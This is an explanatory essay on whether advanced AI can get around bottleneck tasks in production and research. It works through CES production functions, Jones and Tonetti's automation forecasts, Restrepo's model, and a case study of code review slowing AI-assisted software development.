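# Can advanced AI route around bottlenecks in production and research?

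## What a bottleneck task is and how it can cap output

A bottleneck task is one whose limited supply caps total output however much the other tasks expand. Economists use the idea to explain why very capable AI might add only modestly to growth. Even if AI makes some tasks cheap, the tasks that stay scarce limit total output. Some people who build AI agree that such tasks exist but expect AI to find ways past them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to the economists' view that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth.

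Code review can become a bottleneck in software production when AI speeds up coding. Programmers submit changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. AI has made the code faster to write, but reviewing it takes about as long as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. After ten months, it had nearly reached the target, and AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The volume of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer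 had about twice the load.

A queue for review built up. At the worst point, one merged pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first edit to merge. That figure fell in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller proportion of its pull requests through human review, not because reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests on which a person wrote at least one comment, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If the company had insisted that a person read every change carefully, reviewers' hours would have capped its output, and writing code faster would only have made the queue longer.

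Economists call the steps of such a chain weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones also gives the industrial examples of supply chains during Covid-19 and the ASML machines used to make computer chips.

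### The ceiling in a formula

The usual way to put numbers on this is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a standard formula for output from several inputs. With two inputs of equal weight it reads:

Y = [0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output. K and L traditionally stand for capital and labor, but K can be any input whose supply stays fixed, such as reviewers' hours, and L can be any input that AI makes abundant, such as written code. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 0.5, then when one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, producers increase their use of it relative to the other by only about 0.5%. The formula keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs, which simplifies the algebra but is a strong assumption about a real industry.

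Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the bracket shrinks toward 0.5. Output therefore approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). Since output is 1 when K and L are both 1, this ceiling is also the largest multiple by which output can grow while K is fixed.

When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so even an infinite amount of the abundant input only doubles output. When σ is about 0.71, ρ is −0.4 and the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. This is close to one estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing, an elasticity of 0.7. When σ is about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, because the formula becomes √(KL) as ρ goes to 0, and a hundredfold increase in L raises output tenfold. Above 1, ρ is positive and L^ρ grows without limit as L increases. Forethought's *Will Compute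 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to examine how far a fixed stock of computing power would hold back AI research.

The table gives output for several quantities of L, with K fixed at 1.

| σ | ρ | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
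| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |

Doubling L raises output by 33% in the top row and by 41% in the bottom row, although the top row has a ceiling of 2 and the bottom row has none. Forethought notes that studies of substitution often observe the ratio of labor to capital varying by only about a factor of two. The four rows differ enormously at L = 1,000, but they are hard to tell apart over that range, which makes it hard to settle with data whether output has a ceiling. A forecaster who measures σ at small values of L and uses it to predict a ceiling relies almost entirely on the assumption that σ never changes.

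The ceiling also depends on the fixed input's weight. If that weight is α instead of 0.5, the ceiling becomes α^(1/ρ). At σ = 0.5, a fixed input with a weight of 0.1 caps output at ten times its starting level. The ceiling is very low when the abundant input is a small part of the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) puts software spending at about 2% of the US economy. Everything else then has a weight of 0.98, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% larger.

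The same logic applies to real production, which has many tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ below 1 across a whole range of tasks, and their forecast of a slow acceleration depends on this structure. It makes every task essential. Even if firms had infinite amounts of all the tasks except one, the remaining task would keep total output finite.

### Amodei's claim that intelligence routes around its limits

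Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts a good deal of this and still expects AI to get past many of the limits. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what would still slow them down. His model is an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He offers, as a guess, a list of factors that limit what intelligence can do:

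- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and scientists often have to do experiments in sequence because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound, so a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
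- Constraints from humans, including laws, the requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy that it takes to erase a bit.

He claims that the factors on this list heavily bottleneck intelligence at first, but that intelligence later "increasingly routes around the other factors, even if they never fully dissolve". The exception is physical laws, which he treats as absolute. He suggests that AI might, for example, develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, help create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until trials on people become cheaper or less necessary. For him, the key question is how fast this all happens and in what order.

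Amodei also expects the limits to apply to AI itself. In a footnote, he writes that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually become the constraint. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader on the forum LessWrong argues that he concedes too much there, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are impossible to get around.

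### Automating a task, using less of it, dropping it

Only some of Amodei's examples route around a bottleneck. A bigger accelerator supplies more of the scarce data, while an experiment on cells instead of animals replaces the scarce step with a different one. The difference matters because economists who stress weak links already allow for machines that supply more of a scarce task. Jones and Tonetti define automation as a switch from labor to capital in producing a given task, and Jones expects growth to accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Someone who answers them by predicting that AI will automate the bottleneck has accepted their model, including its premise that production needs the task, and disagrees only about when the automation will happen.

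Routing around a bottleneck means raising output while using less of the scarce task, replacing it with another step, or dropping it. The bottleneck argument assumes that production needs the task. If production can do without it, its scarcity no longer limits output, whether or not a machine could perform the task.

The software company did several of these things at once. Its AI review tools automated code checks. Its human reviewers took on more work mainly by approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while commented reviews stayed at about three a month, so each pull request probably got less human attention. About a third of pull requests had no human review. Some firms go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents that humans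 must not review code.

Whether a task has been automated or dropped depends partly on how it is described. An AI code reviewer automates the task if it is "check the code for faults", but the task is dropped if it is "have a person read the code". Economic models have the same ambiguity. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks that people have always done in some form, such as tilling the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In their model, a new procedure raises productivity in an old task. But many farmers no longer till. They drill seed into unplowed ground and control weeds with herbicide. The list of tasks stays fixed if tilling is renamed "prepare the ground", but if tasks can always be renamed, the claim that every task is essential no longer rules anything out. The claim has content only when the task is defined by something specific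 that is scarce, such as an hour of a reviewer's time or a year of observing patients.

Dropping a task, unlike automating it well, also risks losing whatever the task was there to do. At the software company, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and that programmers did not follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. These early signs are reassuring, but the measures are coarse and miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. If careful reading used to catch such problems, the company's gain in working software is somewhat smaller than the large increase in merged code suggests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describes a similar dispute among programmers, in which one side sees human review as the obstacle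 to AI's promised productivity gains and the other wants people accountable at every step.

### Raising a ceiling and removing it

If a firm learns to use half as much of the scarce input per unit of output, its fixed supply does the work of twice as much, and K in the formula rises from 1 to 2. At σ = 0.5, this raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 4. New methods that make the inputs easier to substitute can raise it much further. With K still at 1, increasing σ from 0.5 to 0.83 raises the ceiling from 2 to 32. Output is still capped in both cases. To remove the ceiling, a firm needs methods that bring σ to 1 or above, or that take K out of the formula.

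A raised ceiling may be enough, however, if it keeps rising. Once the abundant input is so plentiful that output is close to the ceiling, output grows at the same rate as the effective supply of K. If AI could every year halve the reviewer time that a pull request needs, the company's output would double every year, even though review remained the bottleneck. If AI could halve that time only once, output would double once and then stall. Growth therefore depends heavily on whether the savings can continue, and some inputs can only be reduced so far. A trial that has to observe patients for five years takes five years, unless somebody finds an acceptable substitute for the observation.

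Dropping a task removes the limit it placed on output, but in a chain of weak links the next scarcest task then becomes the constraint. A software firm that stops reading its code may then have to wait for someone to decide what to build. Amodei's phrase about factors that never fully dissolve fits a world in which AI keeps raising these limits without removing them. The LessWrong reader considers a stronger possibility, that most of these factors may turn out to impose no lasting limit.

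## Forecasts in which weak links slow growth

How much weak links hold back an economy depends on how quickly they disappear. Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, then simulate how that process would continue with AI. In the simulation that continues past patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. They have revised their numbers between drafts, and they warn in the March 2026 version that the numbers may change again, but growth still accelerates slowly in the revised results.

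Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not visibly raise the rate. Perhaps those inventions only kept growth from slowing, in which case AI may do the same for a while longer. But AI might also automate the research that produces new inventions, and Jones thinks it distinctly possible that growth will then accelerate. In the model he built with Tonetti, automation speeds up research, while the tasks that still need people slow everything down.

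### People and machines on a fixed list of tasks

The model combines its fixed list of essential tasks into output with a CES formula in which σ is 0.3. Within a single task, however, machines can replace people completely. The amount of task i that gets done is

Y_i = ψ_ki K_i + ψ_ℓi L_i

Here K_i and L_i are the machines and people working on the task, and each ψ is how much of the task one unit of machinery or labor can do. A firm switches the task to machines when they become cheaper than people, and by assumption it never switches back.

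At the moment of the switch, machines and people cost the same, so switching saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines go on improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti express this as growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth left over after counting extra capital and labor:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

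The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus miscellaneous gains. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline was about −0.1% a year, the lead was 3.6 percentage points, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Multiplying the lead by capital's share and adding the baseline gives the observed productivity growth of 1.2% a year. On these figures, nearly all of that growth came from improvements in machines.

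The weakest part is the count of automated tasks, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the estimated lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the lead also changed between drafts, from 5 points or more across industries in January, on a slightly different definition, to 3 or more in March.

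### Why they set σ at 0.3

Economists who estimate how readily capital replaces labor almost always find an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that finds a mean of 0.3, a study by Young that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and one by Oberfield and Raval that finds 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than any of these. When wages rise, firms can cut back on the tasks that use labor and can also hand more tasks to machines. The published estimates include both responses, while σ in the model includes only the first.

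Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously and its price has fallen sharply. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have devoted a larger share of their spending to it as it got cheaper.

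This is good evidence that computing complements other inputs, but weaker evidence of how AI will spread. In the model, a machine's share of income falls as it gets better at tasks it already does and rises as it takes over new ones. AI that let computers take over many new kinds of work could reverse the decline in their share.

The gain in output depends heavily on σ. Suppose AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. Output would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and by about 240% if it is 0.75. These figures assume the amount of all other work stays fixed, so they exclude any gain from former office workers moving into it.

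### If machines had kept to their tasks of 1950

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950, but machines and people had still improved at their historical rates. The economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023.

The loss is so large because of weak links. When machines get better at only the same third of the tasks, that work becomes cheap, and capital's share of income falls to practically zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42%. Further improvements in machines then hardly affect total output. In the real economy, machines kept taking over new tasks, which kept their improvements valuable.

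The result depends on σ. The lost share is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the case in which automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. The 87% refers only to productivity growth, and amounts to about 1 percentage point a year in an economy where income per person grew at about 2%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, is consistent with this, putting automation's contribution to all past growth at around half.

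The calculation also assumes that nobody would have responded to the freeze, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted. If automation had stopped in 1950, firms facing rising wages would have had seventy years to look for products and methods that needed less human work. The 87% therefore measures how much automation contributed, but it cannot show that the economy had no other way to grow.

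### Two simulations of the future

In their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas, Q, that raises the productivity of every task. Firms spend a fixed share of output on research, and ideas get harder to find as Q grows. Each time Q doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. New ideas improve machines much more than people, so firms automate more tasks. Output rises, and research spending rises with it.

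No one knows how many tasks will always need people, so they run the model under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The third is their baseline. They also consider two rates of improvement for the machines. One matches the rate in private business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

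| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run, baseline | about 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |
| Long run, people keep 3% of tasks | slows to about 0.5% a year | slows to about 0.5% a year |

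If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The three assumptions about the last tasks make no visible difference for 75 years. They matter far sooner if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, because income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is a sign that the model has left out some limit. Jones and Tonetti describe the simulations as inherently speculative.

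In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, growth is slightly higher in the first simulation and considerably faster in the second, now labeled "Moore's Law Everywhere". Jones still considers the slowness compatible with a transformation. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the American defense research agency's driverless race of 2005. He also warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may make the harms arrive sooner while delaying the benefits. If every link matters, someone who uses AI to break just one, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

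Jones and Tonetti condense the feedback between automation and ideas into a single number, Φ. It is approximately

Φ ≈ [people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / initial growth of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles down if it is below. In the first simulation, which follows past patterns, people improve by 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year and output grows by 3% a year, so Φ is about 1, very close to the threshold. With an automation rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2. Even then, there is a wait of some 40 years while machines take over the last weak links.

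### Where new methods enter

The model's list of tasks is fixed, so a new method can only raise ψ for an existing task. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that some tasks, such as repairing computers, did not always exist. But they point out that when tasks are complements, adding one could easily reduce output, because production then has another link that can fail. They also tried a version with an extra layer of products, in which new goods add value and bring their own tasks. This made the model substantially more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, so they kept the simpler version and left the other for future research.

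That choice is reasonable for measuring past automation, but it excludes most of what routing around a bottleneck would involve. Dropping a task can raise output if adding one can lower it. Suppose a firm has ten equal tasks, all done by people, and finds a way to drop one. If the workers spread themselves over the other nine and the product is just as good, the formula with σ = 0.3 gives a 16% rise in output. Dropping a task has the same effect in the formula as a machine that performs it with infinite productivity, since either way the task no longer limits output.

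The simulations predict a long wait because the last tasks left to humans are the ones machines do worst. But machines' poor performance at these tasks doesn't prevent producers from dropping them, so how long the tasks limit output depends only partly on how quickly machines master them.

The historical data also don't show whether changes to the list of tasks have sped up growth or slowed it. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that an industry performed in 1950 and still performs today, so their count leaves out tasks that firms dropped in between. If firms dropped many tasks that needed people, weak links disappeared faster than 1.7% a year. But firms also took on new tasks, which the count leaves out too.

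### Restrepo's economy without human bottlenecks

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a much more expansive conclusion while still assuming weak links. He assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, which can vary widely between tasks, and that computing power grows without bound. For physical work, he counts energy as part of the computing input and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need.

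Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science as examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics may belong here. This definition of a bottleneck includes more than tasks that cap output. At σ = 1, a fixed input does not cap output, but Restrepo would still call it a bottleneck because it becomes more and more valuable as everything else grows.

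His main result is that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people kept one such task to themselves. As computing power expanded the rest of the economy, an extra hour of that task would become more and more valuable. At some point it would be worth more than the computing power needed to do it, whatever that cost was, and firms would automate it. Once this has happened to all bottleneck work, and if there is no supplementary work, output becomes

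Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is how much output a unit of computing power yields. Doubling Q then roughly doubles output once Q is much larger than H. People still earn wages, because their work saves computing power, but labor's share of income goes to zero. Supplementary work adds a bounded term that does not affect long-run growth.

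Restrepo's result holds for any production formula with constant returns to scale, including one with σ = 0.3. It matches Jones and Tonetti's case in which machines do everything, except that Restrepo's economy does not explode, because he assumes the growth of computing power instead of deriving it. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo describes where an economy ends up if AI can do every task, but gives no dates. Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how long it takes to get there and what happens if AI never can do every task.

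Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, disputes the assumption that every task has a finite cost. Moravec's paradox is that mathematics and logic are fairly easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people find effortless, are hard. Bara supposes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks. In that case, labor keeps a constant share of income however much computing power there is.

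His proof assumes σ = 1, which favors growth. Output can still grow without limit, because abundant cognitive work partly makes up for the fixed supply of physical work. If σ were 0.3, the physical tasks would cap output, as the tasks left to people do when Jones and Tonetti assume that people keep 3% of all tasks.

The reply also depends on automation requiring infinite computing power, or on computing power reaching a limit. In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. With computing power growing at about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. (He mistakenly describes Restrepo as assuming that all tasks require equal computing power.) Human bodies already do this physical work, so an infinite requirement seems hard to justify on physical grounds, while a delay of decades is much easier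 to believe.

Neither author allows for changes in production methods. Restrepo says that the boundary between bottleneck and supplementary work will depend partly on the alternatives available, but his formula for output is fixed. Routing around a bottleneck task would make it supplementary. If firms found another way to get what the task provided, the economy could keep growing while the amount of that task people did stayed fixed.

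### Criticisms from Coey and McCluskey

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas improves all tasks together. He argues that in practice companies would have intense incentives to direct innovation at the bottlenecks. Jones supports the point about incentives when he says that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. His example is radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them.

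But firms had the same incentives to aim research at expensive human work throughout the post-1950 period that the model uses as evidence, and machines still took over only about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. Coey's objection changes the forecast only if AI makes targeted research more productive than it was. He thinks so, because AI could help scientists recombine earlier work and search more efficiently, but he describes the evidence as anecdotes that are still accumulating.

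Directed innovation could produce a machine that does the bottleneck task, which the model already allows for, or a method that needs less of the task. Coey writes only of improving productivity on bottleneck tasks, so his objection applies to routing around them only if it extends to replacing or dropping them. Most of his other suggestions concern automation: adding digital workers to the model, or letting AI improve itself. He also suggests that machines might make people more productive at tasks that still need human labor. This would relieve the bottleneck by saving scarce labor, without automating the task. He concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

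In a July 2026 post on his blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey accepts the model but disputes its inputs. In the fastest scenario of a later draft, which lowers the elasticity σ to 0.2, growth reaches 13% by 2040. McCluskey expects at least 30%. He thinks robots will match a typical person at general labor around 2030, and that the elasticity will stop mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link.

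The formula for Φ partly supports him. All else equal, doubling the automation rate from 1.7% to 3.4% raises Φ by as much as increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.65. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations use the same σ, and the faster machines alone bring the explosion forward to before 2060. The remaining disagreement is mostly about robots. McCluskey claims that AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work, where Bara expects the greatest difficulty. McCluskey is right that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could not show such a change, but that does not establish that the change is happening.

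McCluskey's argument is about automating tasks sooner, except on one point. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep for decades, including caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sports. McCluskey replies that AI needs to outdo people only at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and he doubts that dementia care or sports are among them. If he is right, the economy could grow without automating some human tasks, which is close to Restrepo's idea of supplementary work.

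McCluskey's claim that the elasticity ceases to matter goes too far. It is true in the model once machines do everything, because the model treats capital as a single input that firms can always accumulate. But he also expects weak links to persist after 2030 in the form of energy limits, and how much these would slow growth depends on how easily producers can substitute other inputs for energy.

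## Why inputs substitute more easily when methods can change

Producers can replace one input with another more easily when they can change their methods. A single method may need its inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other. A producer who knows several methods can still substitute by shifting some production to a method that uses different proportions. People who expect AI to get past bottlenecks often rely on a version of this idea, that inputs become easier to substitute as capability rises.

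Suppose there are two ways to make a product. Method 1 needs 1 unit of a scarce input and 1 unit of an abundant input per unit of output. Method 2 needs only 0.2 units of the scarce input, but 5 units of the abundant one. Producers have 100 units of the scarce input and cannot get more.

| Abundant units available | Output with Method 1 only | Output with both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
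| 500 | 100 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 250 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 |

With 500 abundant units, producers maximize output by making about 83 units with each method, which uses up both inputs. Moving one unit of output from Method 1 to Method 2 frees 0.8 scarce units and takes 4 more abundant ones. Five abundant units can therefore replace one scarce unit, although neither method allows any substitution by itself. At 2,500 abundant units, producers make everything by Method 2 and output reaches its limit of 500, five times the limit with Method 1 alone.

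### Jones's theory of long-run substitution

Suppose inventors keep finding methods of this kind. Method 3 needs 0.04 scarce units and 25 abundant ones, Method 4 needs 0.008 and 125, and so on. Each new method raises the ceiling fivefold, but producers need 25 times as much of the abundant input to reach it. When producers have the two inputs in exactly the proportions that one method requires, output equals √(KL), where K is the scarce input and L the abundant one. This is the CES formula at σ = 1. If inventors never run out of new methods, output can keep growing as the abundant input grows, even though every method is completely rigid.

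Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, works out when an economy would have such a list of methods. He models invention as a series of random draws, each of which gives a method's output per unit of capital and per unit of labor. Firms pick the methods that suit the capital and labor they have. Capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other within any one method, but across all the methods, the elasticity of substitution (σ) depends on how rare good draws are.

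Long-run σ equals 1 if the two productivities follow independent Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (λ/x)^φ, where λ is the lowest possible value and φ sets how quickly good draws become rare. If φ is 1, half the ideas that reach any given level of productivity also reach double that level. Producers can then keep trading productivity in the abundant input for productivity in the scarce one at the same percentage rate. The input for which good ideas are rarer gets the larger weight in the formula.

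The argument for the Pareto assumption is indirect. Jones cites the economist Samuel Kortum, who showed that models in which growth comes from searching for ideas can produce steady growth only if the ideas are Pareto-distributed. American growth has been steady, which is some evidence for the assumption if growth does come from this kind of search. Tom Davidson has since applied the theory to AI research.

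### What happens if good methods are rarer

Growiec (2011), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, replaces the Pareto distribution with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance that an idea exceeds x is e^(−(x/λ)^α). This makes very good ideas much rarer. If α is 1, 37% of the ideas that reach λ also reach 2λ, but only about 2% of those that reach 4λ also reach 8λ. As producers cut their use of the scarce input, each further saving therefore takes more and more of the abundant one. At any given state of research, output per scarce unit has a maximum, no matter how much of the abundant input they use.

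Having a choice of methods still makes the inputs easier to substitute, but σ stays below 1. If each method is rigid, σ for the whole economy is 1/(1 + α). More generally, Growiec's formula implies that this choice multiplies the ceiling on output by 2^(1/α) when the two inputs have equal weight. The ceiling doubles at α = 1, which Growiec expects under fairly general conditions, and rises sixteenfold at α = 0.25.

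Growiec prefers the Weibull distribution because a method consists of many parts. If the parts are perfect complements, the worst one determines how well the method works, as when a cheap rubber seal failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each method's quality is then the minimum of many random draws. A theorem in statistics shows that such minimums approach a Weibull distribution even if the quality of the parts is Pareto-distributed. The weakest part of each method therefore keeps σ below 1 for the economy, even though inventors can make as many attempts as they like and firms keep only the best.

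Perfect complementarity is an extreme assumption, and Growiec concedes that strengths in one part of a design can often make up for faults in another. A cheap seal can also get a backup. But Jones's result also depends on the assumption that a method's two productivities are independent. *A New Class of Production Functions* (Growiec, 2006) keeps the Pareto distributions and drops only that assumption. Some forms of dependence then lead back to a CES formula with σ below 1. In a later version of the paper, Growiec notes that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn his result.

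Theory therefore gives good reason to expect σ to be higher when methods can change, but much weaker reason to expect it to reach 1. For σ to reach 1, methods that use extremely little of the scarce input would have to exist and be only moderately hard to find.

### Estimates for the short run and the long run

Firms seem to choose methods that suit the inputs around them. *The World Technology Frontier* (Caselli and Coleman, 2006) compares how efficiently countries use skilled and unskilled workers. Rich countries, where skilled workers are plentiful, use them more efficiently than poor countries do. Compared with poor countries, they use unskilled workers less efficiently relative to skilled workers, and possibly in absolute terms too. Caselli and Coleman's explanation is that firms in each country choose among technologies that trade off the productivity of one kind of worker against that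 of the other.

Hendricks and Schoellman, in *Skilled Labor Productivity and Cross-country Income Differences*, prove that choosing from a menu of this shape has the same effect on output as having a fixed technology with a higher σ, which they call the long-run elasticity. They estimate that this elasticity is between 4.5 and 7.8 for skilled and unskilled labor, depending on how much schooling counts as skilled. Conventional short-run estimates are between 1.5 and 2.

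The evidence comes from people who moved to the United States from poor countries. Migrants take their skills with them, so the change in their pay shows how differently the two economies value the same skills. Skilled workers are scarce in poor countries. If firms there could not adapt their methods, skilled workers would earn a large premium at home and gain far less from moving than unskilled workers would. With a long-run elasticity of 2, unskilled workers would gain at least 4.5 times as much as skilled workers. In the data, pay rises by a factor of 3 to 3.7 for unskilled migrants and a little over 2 for skilled migrants, so the unskilled gain at most about 1.6 times as much.

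The estimate has some weaknesses. If the data understate the gains of the least educated migrants, the elasticity falls to between 3 and 4. Rich countries may also have technology that favors skilled workers for reasons unrelated to how many skilled workers they have. In another version of the model, where machinery raises the productivity of skilled workers in particular, the long-run elasticity is in line with conventional estimates.

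A larger difficulty in applying this result to AI is that skilled and unskilled workers are fairly good substitutes even before methods change. When σ starts below 1, the same formula leaves it below 1. Suppose the menu that raises σ from 2 to 4.5 for workers allowed as much flexibility for the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's forecast, where they set σ at 0.3. The long-run value would be about 0.53, and with equal weights the ceiling on output would rise from 1.3 to 2.2 times output's starting level.

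Capital and labor are closer to the case that matters. Most estimates of σ between them are below 1, even though some already include changes of method, but the history of capital's share of income in the United States suggests a higher long-run value. Capital has grown much faster than labor for a long time. If σ were below 1 and research improved both inputs equally, capital's share would have fallen toward zero, and it has not. A long-run σ of 1 would explain this, but so would research that concentrates on whichever input is scarce.

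### Why search goes to the bottleneck

In the earlier example with 500 abundant units and only Method 1, an invention that halves the method's need for the scarce input doubles output, while one that halves its need for the abundant input is worthless because producers already have 400 units they cannot use. The CES formula implies the same incentive in a weaker form. If σ is 0.5 and the abundant input is ten times as plentiful as the scarce one, a 1% improvement in the productivity of the scarce input raises output by about 0.91%, compared with 0.09% for the abundant input.

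The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1969 that, although almost any cost saving is welcome, particular problems act as "focusing devices" that direct inventors' efforts. A strike, a sudden loss of supplies or a mismatch between two linked steps of production shows inventors where a solution would be profitable immediately. In the British textile industry, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. New spinning machines relieved that shortage in the 1760s and 1770s. Weaving then became the slow step, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785.

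The textile case supports the claim that bottlenecks prompt people to look for ways around them, but the search can take a long time. The spinning jenny, the first of the important new spinning machines, came about thirty years after the flying shuttle. Much of the delay came from how few people were working on the problem and how slowly they could test their designs. AI might make up for a shortage of people more easily than it could speed up testing.

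Daron Acemoglu formalized the incentive in his theory of directed technical change. In his models, two forces determine which input researchers try to improve. Scarcity makes an input expensive, so improving it is more profitable. But an abundant input offers a bigger market for tools that use it. When σ is below 1, the effect of scarcity is stronger and research goes mainly to the scarce input.

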